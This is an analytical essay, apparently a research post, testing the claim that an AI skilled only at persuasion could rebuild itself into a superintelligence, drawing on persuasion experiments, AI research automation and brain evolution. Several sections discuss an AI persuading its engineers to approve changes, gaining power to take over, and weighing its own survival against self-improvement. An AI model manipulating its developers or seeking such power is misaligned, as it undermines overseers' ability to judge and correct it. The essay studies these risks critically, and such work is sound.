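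This argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine can acquire the strengths it would combine. A preacher may persuade partly because he shares his listeners' faith and has led their parents' funerals. The experiments so far also show only small gains from combining strategies and tailoring messages. In the petition experiment, a strategy that let the model mix all the others raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy, and personal information added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. These results are the closest thing to a direct test of the argument, and they don't support it, but they are weak tests because a few minutes with a stranger leave little time to learn what persuades them.

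The post about leaders also doesn't fully support the persuasion story. Lenin and Bonaparte show that limited persuasive skill can be enough to take over a country, but not that the skill has no limit.

A better argument for future growth is that hardly anyone has seriously trained AI for persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many as the 2025 team used to train its reply-picking model. Training on that many could considerably increase short-term effects. According to the post, however, listeners' stated opinions just after a chat are a poor guide to lasting belief, and data on lasting belief takes months to collect.

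The current advantage, though, is limited by how fast people read. At about 294 words a reply, the AI sent each listener roughly 1,900 words. The slowed version, with a third as many claims, was 4.2 points less persuasive. If the logarithmic pattern continues, tripling the claims again would gain about another four points, but the listener would have some 5,700 words to read. That would take more than 20 minutes at an ordinary pace, no matter how fast the AI is.

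### How far the results are from "unbounded"

Completely persuading someone who starts at the midpoint of the opinion scale would shift them 50 points. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments averaged about 13 points, and the estimated maximum from 2025 was 15.9. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, raising the average from 13 to 50 through size alone would take about 23 such increases. Size alone would therefore improve persuasion slowly, though nobody expects it to be the only source of progress.

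Odds, which have no upper limit, give a similar picture. Persuading 48% of opponents means odds of 0.92, compared with 0.52 for the most successful group of human persuaders. That is a real advantage, but 0.92 is far below the odds of 99 or 999 that a system would have if almost nobody could resist it.

Four kinds of measurement would narrow the gap between these results and the claim.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. More of the effect remained at shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small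 experiment, found that changes in moral judgment had not faded after two weeks. A rebuild takes longer than these shorter periods, so the persuader would have to keep talking to people to maintain the effect.

*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that a persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if it can bring listeners back before the effect wears off. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a covert version of this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

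Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But the covert arguments were brief, so we can't infer much from the experiment about what eight weeks of full, open argument would do. The persuader would use that kind of argument on its engineers, and its effect still needs to be tested.

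An AI with unlimited persuasive skill should succeed even with people who are on their guard, but current systems lose much of their effect on such people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a few sentences explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings of this kind cut the change in opinion by 48%. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training also became less likely to go along with an AI's persuasion. AI developers already know everything in the warning, so results from unsuspecting volunteers probably overstate how much an AI could persuade developers.

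These experiments asked people for no more than a signature or a pound. Tests that asked for larger sums, or for commitments that take weeks of work, would come closer to what the persuader needs, though there are ethical limits on what researchers can ask.

*Risks from AI persuasion* proposes a test that covers two of these. Testers warn people that an AI may lie to them and show them fake evidence, then let them talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them trust it more than any other source for the next few days. The paper gives a 15% chance that AI will reach that level at least a year before it can plan strategically over long periods, but calls this and similar estimates "very made-up numbers". Passing would go far beyond the published results but still fall well short of persuading anyone of anything.

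### Persuaders that were already general

The systems that beat the debaters were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which are general models instructed to persuade, unlike the persuader in the original story, which is bad at everything else. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest. Producing 37 checkable claims about any of ten policies takes broad knowledge, so the models' advantage in persuasion depended on their generality.

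This doesn't refute Sam Altman's forecast that superhuman persuasion would come before superintelligence, because a system can out-argue champions without being superintelligent. But in these experiments persuasive skill appeared together with general ability, so they provide no example of a narrow persuader that could later become general.

The 2025 experiments show that, to some extent, a model can be more persuasive without being more capable in general. One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which the researchers believed to be considerably larger. The small model with 8 billion weights came closest to a specialist, since its persuasive effect rose by half without it learning anything else, but a version of GPT-4o still chose its replies.

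## Checking whether the skill can reach the system's own design

A research team made the small model more persuasive, and the model's own skill at persuasion did not contribute. For the claim to hold, greater skill has to lead to better changes to the system itself, and every way that could happen requires something besides the skill.

### Routes from a skill to a changed system

A system could change its design most directly by editing its own code or weights. To do this, it needs access to the files, computing power to run the new version, an idea of what to change and a way to tell whether the change helped. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest form, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only if it can prove the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody knows how to prove this for a network with billions of weights, so developers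 change something, run the result and compare scores.

A system could also produce better training data for its successor instead of changing its own code, or divide the work among many specialized agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts both as mechanisms of recursive self-improvement. If a persuasive system trains its successor on example conversations, something still has to select the good ones.

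Alternatively, the system can persuade researchers to change it. This requires researchers who know how to improve such a system, managers who will give them the machines, and tests that show whether they succeeded. The process can still count as recursive improvement, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. To meet that condition, the system's greater persuasiveness would have to lead the researchers to do better work.

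The remaining route is to obtain money, staff and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this route in its model of AI progress. In the model, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes the next AI more capable. The paper treats it as self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI companies.

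Training a larger model is the persuader's best route, because developers can often get a better model this way using much the same method and no new idea. The project still needs chips and electricity that someone is willing to sell, and staff who can run the training. Each step also costs more than the last, and if the budget grows tenfold each time, a project that starts at $100 million costs $1 trillion four steps later.

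### Knowing which change is an improvement

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into surgery when their doctors could not. Socrates gets him to agree that an orator "need not know the truth about things" to be more convincing than an expert, as long as the audience is ignorant too. But Gorgias's patients recover because a doctor knows how to operate. If the city made Gorgias its physician, as he says it would, his eloquence would not help him perform surgery. An AI system skilled in persuasion is in much the same position when it tries to modify itself.

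Suppose three engineers each favor a different change to the persuader. One wants more training conversations, another a different way of scoring them, and the third a larger base model. The persuader can get any of these changes adopted, but its skill at persuasion doesn't help it choose among them. That skill could even make the choice worse, because engineers who have been won over stop raising objections, which were some of the best evidence about which changes were bad. As the system becomes more persuasive, the engineers' agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a change is good.

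Persuasion can't make a training run succeed, so engineers have to learn what works by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A persuader that wins a larger budget would therefore spend most of it on learning what works. If the goal is greater persuasiveness, each experiment also needs human listeners, who can't be sped up the way a computer can.

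As long as people supply the knowledge, progress runs at roughly their pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If winning approval and money takes a fifth of the time between one version of the persuader and the next, and technical work takes the rest, a perfect persuader would eliminate that fifth and make the cycle 1.25 times as fast. An even more persuasive successor could not save any more time on approval and funding. It could recruit more engineers to speed up the technical work, but only until it had recruited everyone who could usefully help.

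Software has the same problem. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026), drawing on the *Hyperagents* work, notes that an agent improved by a fixed program inherits that program's limits, and that adding a second program to improve the first only moves the bottleneck up a level. Similarly, a persuader could get a company to hire better engineers, but the persuader's progress would then depend on how well the company's managers can recognize a good engineer. The comparison isn't exact, because people learn, unlike a fixed program, and AI research advances with or without a persuader's encouragement. But the persuader would benefit from that progress without causing it.

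The system would also have to want the rebuild. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved version threatens the original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens people. An AI skilled only in persuasion would have more reason to worry than one that could program, because it couldn't inspect the engineers' work to see whether the new version would keep its goals. The argument is weaker for a system that is indifferent to its own survival, and it doesn't apply if the developers were going to rebuild the system anyway.

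### Unlimited persuasion and general knowledge

An unlimited persuader can convince any expert of anything. If it does this by answering every expert's technical objections, it must already understand all of their fields. Bostrom's "AI-complete" remark then applies, and the system's later growth would not be an example of one skill turning into all the others.

Or it might get an engineer to agree without answering her objections, because she likes or trusts it, or through some other influence unrelated to the subject. Such a system could really be narrow, but it couldn't tell her what to build. She leaves the conversation certain that the change will work, but when she tries it, the test scores fall.

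A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* ran into this dilemma when trying to imagine superhuman skill at psychological manipulation without superintelligence. The commenter wrote that one could probably call such a system a narrow AI, but that the skill might require so much generality that the system would be "essentially an AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

A defender could reply that the persuader doesn't need to be able to convince every person of every claim. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this point about persuasion in general: an AI could be dangerously convincing on plausible matters without being able to make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3, and the author doubts that AIs would need that level of skill. Getting a rebuild approved might only require convincing a few people that the project is worth funding. This reply is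 reasonable, but it removes both the reason for thinking that the persuader must already be general and any reason for thinking that it knows how to improve AI.

### A persuader that draws on experts

A system that was very good with people but only moderately good at engineering may be a middle case. AI researchers know many things they haven't written down, such as which experiments failed and which results they distrust. The system might get them to pool what they know, even though some of them work for rival companies or dislike each other.

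A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a similar case, in which several talented people are attached to a likeable but not necessarily smart AI and, among other things, improve its capabilities. The commenter thinks that even five slightly above-average people with different skills would achieve a lot if they all trusted each other through a shared intermediary. Groups can become better at solving problems without any member becoming smarter. In an essay published by Edge, Bostrom gives the examples of scientific journals, anonymous peer review and better collaboration tools.

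How much this supports the claim depends on who combines the facts. Suppose one engineer mentions that training becomes unstable late in a run, and another mentions a recent change to the order of the training data. Someone has to notice that the second fact might explain the first. If the system notices, it is using engineering knowledge, and its skill at persuasion only helped it collect the facts. If the engineers notice because the system brought them together, the system has done the job of an excellent research manager.

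A manager like that could produce large gains at first, but the experts have only so much unshared knowledge. Once they are telling each other everything, a system twice as good at getting them to talk can add little, and the group has to wait for new discoveries. So the middle case seems real, but it looks more like a single large gain than a process in which each gain leads to another.

An experiment could check this by giving two similar teams of engineers the same budget to improve the same model, with a persuasive AI coordinating one team's work. The researchers would count each team's changes that passed a fixed set of technical tests, to see whether persuasion helps at all. They would then give the coordinated team a more persuasive AI with no additional technical knowledge and check whether its count rose further, to see whether more persuasion keeps helping. The existing persuasion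 experiments can't be used to answer either question because they measured opinions, signatures and donations.

### Gaining power without gaining intelligence

Defenders of the persuasion route have a good case that it could lead to power. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argues that a system with superhuman social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it, and that ordinary social skill plus a lot of money would probably work too. Neither plan needs more than human-level strategy. *Slightly super persuasion will do* adds that the leaders an AI backed could order their subjects to build whatever was needed, as twentieth-century dictators did, and gives Stalin's atomic bomb as an example.

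Another commenter on the same post asks what such a system would do with its power if it could persuade anyone but couldn't run a civilization without people, solve robotics or come up with the most difficult insights. The commenter wonders how the result would differ from a chief executive who chose a set of values and convinced everybody to live by them. Someone replies that the AI would persuade people to speed up the deployment of robots that could run things without them, and then take over. The reply may be correct about the danger, but it assumes that people can design those robots. The system still depends on people for everything except persuasion. Even an AI that could design its own successors would need people to keep it running for some time. Clark thinks self-sufficient AI depends on humanoid robots.

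Stalin's bomb illustrates the difference between power and intelligence. He had the power to order the project, but physicists designed the weapon, and he was no better at physics afterwards. Similarly, gaining control of a country would not in itself change an AI's weights. The AI could order an enormous research program, which might in time produce a superintelligence, but so could any government with enough money and the same scientists.

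Intelligence can also grow without a matching gain in power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticizes Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is the spectacular success of humans after a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A commenter attributes the huge rise in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years to accumulated culture rather than intelligence. Another replies that intelligence clearly mattered too, since Stone Age people had already spread across the planet and chimpanzees never did.

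An extremely persuasive AI could therefore be a serious threat without becoming a superintelligence. Rejecting the claim about self-improvement is no reason to worry less about the concentration of power. Evidence that an AI could win elections or take over a company is also not evidence that it could improve its own design.

### Why programming and AI research are different

Cunningham and colleagues split AI capabilities into those that help find better algorithms and those that affect the wider economy. Only the first kind enters the central feedback loop, where better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. They measure a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links, so the loop breaks if any link has zero strength. Skill at Go doesn't help find better algorithms. Skill at persuasion doesn't directly help either, so a persuasive system would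 have to rely on the slower loop through money and computing power, and on whatever it can get from people.

Programming is directly linked to an AI system's own design. Anthropic divides the work of building an advanced model into engineering (which includes writing code and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results). Claude, the company's own AI, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026.

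Programming also avoids much of the persuader's difficulty, because a computer can check many of the results. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures don't represent speedups in real training. But the system in this test can write a change, run it, and learn within minutes whether it was an improvement, which no conversation with an engineer allows.

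AI research is an even more direct starting point than programming, since it is the skill of building AI. Many researchers think the two skills are close. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with programming to doing research on its own. One said that a model "really good at coding is almost already very good at ML R&D", or machine-learning research.

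Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two thought the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones. The persuader has the same problem more severely, since a programmer can at least test the ideas that are easy to test.

Anthropic's own results are consistent with this. Its AI agents spent 800 cumulative hours on an open AI safety problem about how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, whereas two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

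In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' research judgment was improving but was still well behind that of people at their best.

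By November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors. All of that work is programming and research, and general models do it alongside people.

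Even a direct link may reach only part of the design. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with a model's basic architecture, where results are harder to check. Some of the easier parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level routines that run a model's calculations already reach 50% of their maximum efficiency, even the best programmer can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms and at other easily checked work, while the abilities that most of the economy needs improve much more slowly.

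## Judging the argument that one core ability underlies all the others

A system that improves faster at one kind of work stays narrow unless the gains spread to other kinds. Many people expect them to spread because they believe, chiefly on the evidence of the human species, that performance in every domain depends mostly on one underlying ability. On this view, a system with enough of that ability for one task would soon manage the rest.

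Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who were better at finding food, avoiding predators and dealing with their neighbors, because they left more surviving offspring. Their descendants proved theorems about infinite sets and landed on the Moon, though selection had never acted on skill at mathematics or rocket engineering. If selection on a few ancestral problems could produce such general ability, then training an AI hard enough on a few modern problems might also produce it.

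Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI ruin* that a "relatively simple core structure" makes complicated cognitive machines work. Without it, he says, we would have only many unrelated special-purpose solutions, and nobody would have walked on the Moon. His colleague Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, gives a reason to expect training to find this core: different tasks teach many of the same lessons about how to think accurately. A hunter tracking an antelope from a hoofprint and a doctor diagnosing a patient from a fever are both reasoning from effects to causes.

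Yudkowsky adds that a system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions about the world, which training penalizes, and that correcting the belief tends to improve other predictions too. He also argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for one works for the other.

If all this is right, a system trained hard enough on persuasion might acquire the core ability and so become good at chemistry and AI design as well. But persuasion and chemistry have much less in common than red and blue cars do, and persuasion training also gives an unusual kind of feedback. Suppose the system tells a listener that a bridge is safe. If it is scored on whether the listener believes it, it gets the same score for convincing the listener whether or not the bridge is safe. Training therefore makes the system's beliefs about listeners more accurate,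 but it improves its beliefs about bridges only as far as listeners can catch its mistakes.

### Social competition and the growth of the brain

One theory of human evolution holds that our ancestors became intelligent largely by trying to outwit each other. If that is right, something close to persuasion has already grown into general intelligence once, which would greatly strengthen the case that an AI's skill at persuasion could do the same.

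Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes reason impressively in laboratories when they seem to have little use for reasoning in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months had plentiful food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Even the cleverest practical skills, such as a chimpanzee's use of a probe to fish for termites, appeared to come from trial and error or from copying others. Dealing with other apes was harder, because an animal that wants to change a rival's behavior has to anticipate the rival's response and its own next move, as a chess player does.

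Humphrey thought this could become a ratchet. If animals that outwit their fellows have more offspring, the next generation is cleverer on average, and each animal needs still more intelligence to get ahead. He also suggested that the skill might spread beyond social life, arguing in a summary quoted in the blog post *Nicholas Humphrey* (2010) that styles of thinking suited to social problems affect how primates behave "even towards the inanimate".

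Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularized the idea as "Machiavellian intelligence", the title of a book they edited in 1988. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested the idea in 1992 by comparing 38 genera of primates. He found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the part of the brain most associated with learning and processing information. He found no such relationship between neocortex size and the share of fruit in their diet.

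Later work with more species found nearly the opposite. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used data on more than 140 species, while the older studies used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. After allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system explained the differences. Fruit is scattered, seasonal and often hard to open, so getting it may take more thought, and it supplies the energy that a large brain needs. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that in humans technological skill may have come first, and that social life then made use of the same parts of the brain. That would reverse the order the persuasion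 argument needs, in which social skill comes first.

The dispute continued. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 128 species with a method that lets brains adapt gradually to a new way of life. Body size alone explained about 80% of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the rest. More complex mating systems were associated with larger brains, but larger groups were associated with very slightly smaller ones. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the answer depends partly on how the brain is measured. Social life was consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body.

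Correlations like these can't show what caused what. Large groups may favor large brains, or large brains may make large groups possible. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to get around this by building a model of the causes. In the model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, and this division evolves. Her brain uses a lot of energy, but it stores skills that help her get more. They varied the mix of problems she faced and looked for the mix that produced an adult with a human-sized brain (about 1.3 kg) and body (about 51 kg).

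| Kind of problem | Example | Share in the best match |
|---|---|---|
| One individual against nature | Foraging alone | 60% |
| Partners against nature | Foraging together | 30% |
| Group against group | Two pairs competing for food | 10% |
| Individual against individual | Manipulating a rival | About 0% |

In the best match, problems posed by nature made the brain larger and social problems made it smaller. Cooperation shrank the brain because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of their own. Competition between individuals sometimes enlarged the brain, but the body was then smaller than a human's. The results on arms races are the most relevant here because arms races are the mechanism behind Humphrey's ratchet. When competition between groups was fairly common and cooperation was substantial, brain size could repeatedly rise and fall, or collapse. Clever rivals made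 energy so hard to obtain that a larger brain no longer brought in enough to make up for the energy it used, and individuals did better by reproducing early.

In the model, skills are useful only for obtaining energy, so it leaves out competition for mates and rank, where a talent for manipulation might be most useful. Its percentages also come from fitting the model to known brain and body sizes, and nobody has observed how early humans divided their time. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes an updated version in which brain growth again results from a difficult environment and accumulated culture, with no contribution from cooperation or competition. But this version builds on the same model, so it adds little independent support.

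Other animals show that large brains don't require a social life. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains for their size among invertebrates, though many live alone and some eat each other. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in species living in shallow water or on the seafloor, but no relationship between brain size and sociality. But they also cite a review of many kinds of animals that found a positive link between sociality and cognition. So social competition may well have contributed to human intelligence, but the evidence is too divided to treat it as the main cause.

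Even if Humphrey was entirely right, an AI persuader would lack part of his ratchet, which depends on rivals getting cleverer too. The persuader's human listeners don't evolve between training runs, so once it has learned to persuade them, it is no longer under pressure to think harder. Developers could train it against AI listeners that learn to resist, but it might then become expert at persuading those instead of people. Humphrey also expected the ratchet to stop eventually, because settling a social argument would take more time than an animal could spare.

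### Ability as accumulated knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a simple core ability explains much. In a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he argued that a capable mind differs from a poor one mainly in how many particular useful things it knows, and much less in its basic design. He drew on Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from his work on Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little. On this view, a system that excels at persuasion knows a great deal about persuading people, but that knowledge would do little to help it learn chemistry.

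Yudkowsky put much more weight on design, and pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have a space program. He has since added the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. According to MIRI's essay, within about a day it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This is strong evidence that a good learning method can make inherited knowledge unnecessary in some domains. Go is an unusually favorable domain, though, because its rules are short and complete and a computer can play millions of games overnight. Chemistry and human institutions have no comparable set of rules that a program can practice on.

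Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, uses history to argue for the importance of accumulated knowledge. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded at Cooper Creek while returning from a crossing of Australia. The Yandruwandha people there ate a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate it too, but without the full preparation that makes it safe, and both men died. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and every reason to use it, but they lacked a recipe that generations of people had worked out.

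Henrich also discusses an experiment in which two-year-old children and chimpanzees took the same tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from a demonstration. On this evidence, human generality does come from a social skill, but that skill is learning from others, not influencing them as a persuader does. Current language models acquired their breadth in much the same way, by training on text that people had written, before anyone trained them to persuade.

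*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, presents a mathematical model of this idea in which larger brains evolve to hold more knowledge. According to Basava and colleagues' summary, most conditions lead to animals that learn mainly by themselves, and only a narrow set leads to a takeoff in which culture and brains keep enlarging each other.

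Soares acknowledges the objection that humans may have gained their power from culture rather than from something special about their brains, but he declines to argue the point. Quintin Pope makes the case for culture in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argues that ancestral brains improved steadily for a long time without much effect, because most of what an individual learned died with that individual. Once culture could pass that learning on, knowledge accumulated far faster than it ever had through evolution. He sees no comparable body of wasted learning that AI research could suddenly start to use.

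Yudkowsky's own chronology fits this account quite well. He places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, with most advanced technology arriving in a burst near the end. Brains hardly changed during that burst, so they can't explain its timing, though they do explain why it happened to humans. A chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't grow up to study physics, even with access to books. General ability seems to have needed both a brain that could learn almost anything and a very large stock of things to learn.

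Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies similar reasoning to machines. Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each developed for a task such as translation, chip design or legal research. One service would develop new ones. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, without any single system being good at everything or needing to rewrite itself. Persuasion would be one of these services, and improving it would not improve the others. Since then the leading laboratories have built general models that each handle thousands of tasks, which counts against his picture of separate services. His account of where new abilities come from has held up better, since people and AI tools still add them through research and training, much of it aimed at particular kinds of work.

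In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account the system's prior knowledge and experience. With enough practice data, developers can train a system to almost any level of skill. A persuader that has learned from 50 million conversations might therefore be extremely skilled and still learn new skills slowly. Researchers could test this by giving the persuader and its base model the same unfamiliar task and counting the examples each needs to learn it. If persuasion training had strengthened a core ability, the persuader should need fewer.

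### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

Some critics of the idea of a general core ability appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems, and he and William Macready proved a similar result for search methods in 1997. In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet cited these theorems to argue that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems.

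A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and two forecasters see two days of weather and predict the third. One always predicts the same weather as the second day, and the other always predicts the opposite. The three days can go eight ways. The third day matches the second in four of them and differs in the other four, so each forecaster is right in half the cases, as any other rule would be.

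The result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next nine times in ten, the first forecaster is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't help us choose between the two forecasters.

Averaging over all possible problems gives most of the weight to problems with no pattern. Of all sequences of a thousand wet and dry days, fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that saves more than ten symbols. The rest are essentially noise that no mind could predict. The real world is much more orderly. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and simple explanations often keep working. A method that exploits such regularities can do well on an enormous range of real problems even if it does no better than chance averaged over all possible ones. Yudkowsky made this reply to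 Chollet in 2017, and it is correct. The core structure he describes is meant to suit only orderly environments.

But an orderly world doesn't guarantee that one skill leads to the rest, because some regularities hold nearly everywhere while others apply in only one domain. For example, people tend to trust a speaker who seems to share their values, but knowing this doesn't help find a bug in a compiler. A system could become very persuasive by learning thousands of such facts. Only experiments can settle how much of its skill rests on regularities that other domains share.

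### What kind of precedent humans are

Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but this single target required a wide range of abilities, so the human case is not a clear example of narrow training producing general ability. Our ancestors had to judge distances, remember where water was, make tools, care for children and follow what others were saying, often on the same day. A system trained to persuade people in ten-minute conversations has an equally simple target but much less varied tasks. Conversations can cover any subject, which narrows the difference, but the system only has to talk about toolmaking, for example, and never has to make a tool that works.

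Humans are also the only species, out of a great many, to have developed general ability. Baboons live in complicated groups, killer whales hunt together and teach their young, and octopuses solve difficult practical problems. Natural selection worked on all of them for millions of years, but none of them does mathematics. We notice the human case partly because only a species like ours could ask about it. It proves that strong selection can produce general ability, but gives no reason to think it usually does. AI developers can choose their training far more deliberately than evolution did, so general ability may emerge more often in machines, but we can't estimate how much more often from the animal cases.

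The Moon landing was also less of an individual achievement than the argument implies. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo program, using mathematics and metallurgy developed over centuries. No one person could have designed the rocket alone. The human precedent includes no individual with close to the breadth of a superintelligence.

The largest difference is that natural selection shaped human brains from outside, and our ancestors' growing intelligence did not make selection any better at designing brains. Soares notes that humans outstripped the other animals even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds that recursive self-improvement would require. This strengthens his argument, since it means that AI could become dangerous without modifying itself, but it removes most of the support for the claim about a self-modifying persuader. The human case is evidence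 of transfer, the third of the five conditions, because it shows that a process that never rewards mathematics can produce a mathematician. It provides no example of a skill that gave someone access to the design of their own mind, or of redesigned minds that were each better at the next redesign.

Culture did compound in human history, and Yudkowsky's 2002 paper uses it as the example of weak self-improvement. A group of AI systems could also accumulate knowledge, by keeping notes and tools that later systems use, and it would not matter much whether any of them was persuasive.

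If training for persuasion produced a general mind in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the developers' training would have made it general before any self-modification began. The sign of this would be a model getting better at unrelated tasks while people are still training it to persuade.

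## Testing whether training in one domain improves others

Researchers look for that sign by training a model on one kind of task and checking whether it also gets better at others. Any such improvement would count as transfer, which the third of the five conditions requires. Most experiments so far have trained models on mathematics, logic or games, where a program can score the answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about persuasion.

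DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, though people often remember AlphaZero as one program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. Each network started from random weights and played only its own game. The same learning method worked for all three games, but the Go network used nothing the chess network had learned.

Language models made it possible to put a number on transfer. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on ordinary text and then on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. They worked out how much extra Python the second group would have needed to predict code equally well. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

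*T* = *k* × *F*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

*T* is the amount of extra Python that would have helped the model as much as the text training did, *F* is the amount of Python it was trained on, *N* is its number of weights, and *k* is a constant, about 19,000 with data measured in characters. For a model with 100 million weights and 10 million characters of Python, *T* is about 380 million characters, so the text helped as much as adding 38 times the Python the model already had. Making the model ten times larger multiplies *T* by 2.4. Using ten times as much Python raises *T* by only half, so the text matters less as the amount of real code grows.

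This is strong transfer, but it comes from text about almost everything. The persuader would need it to come from one narrow skill.

### How a transfer experiment works

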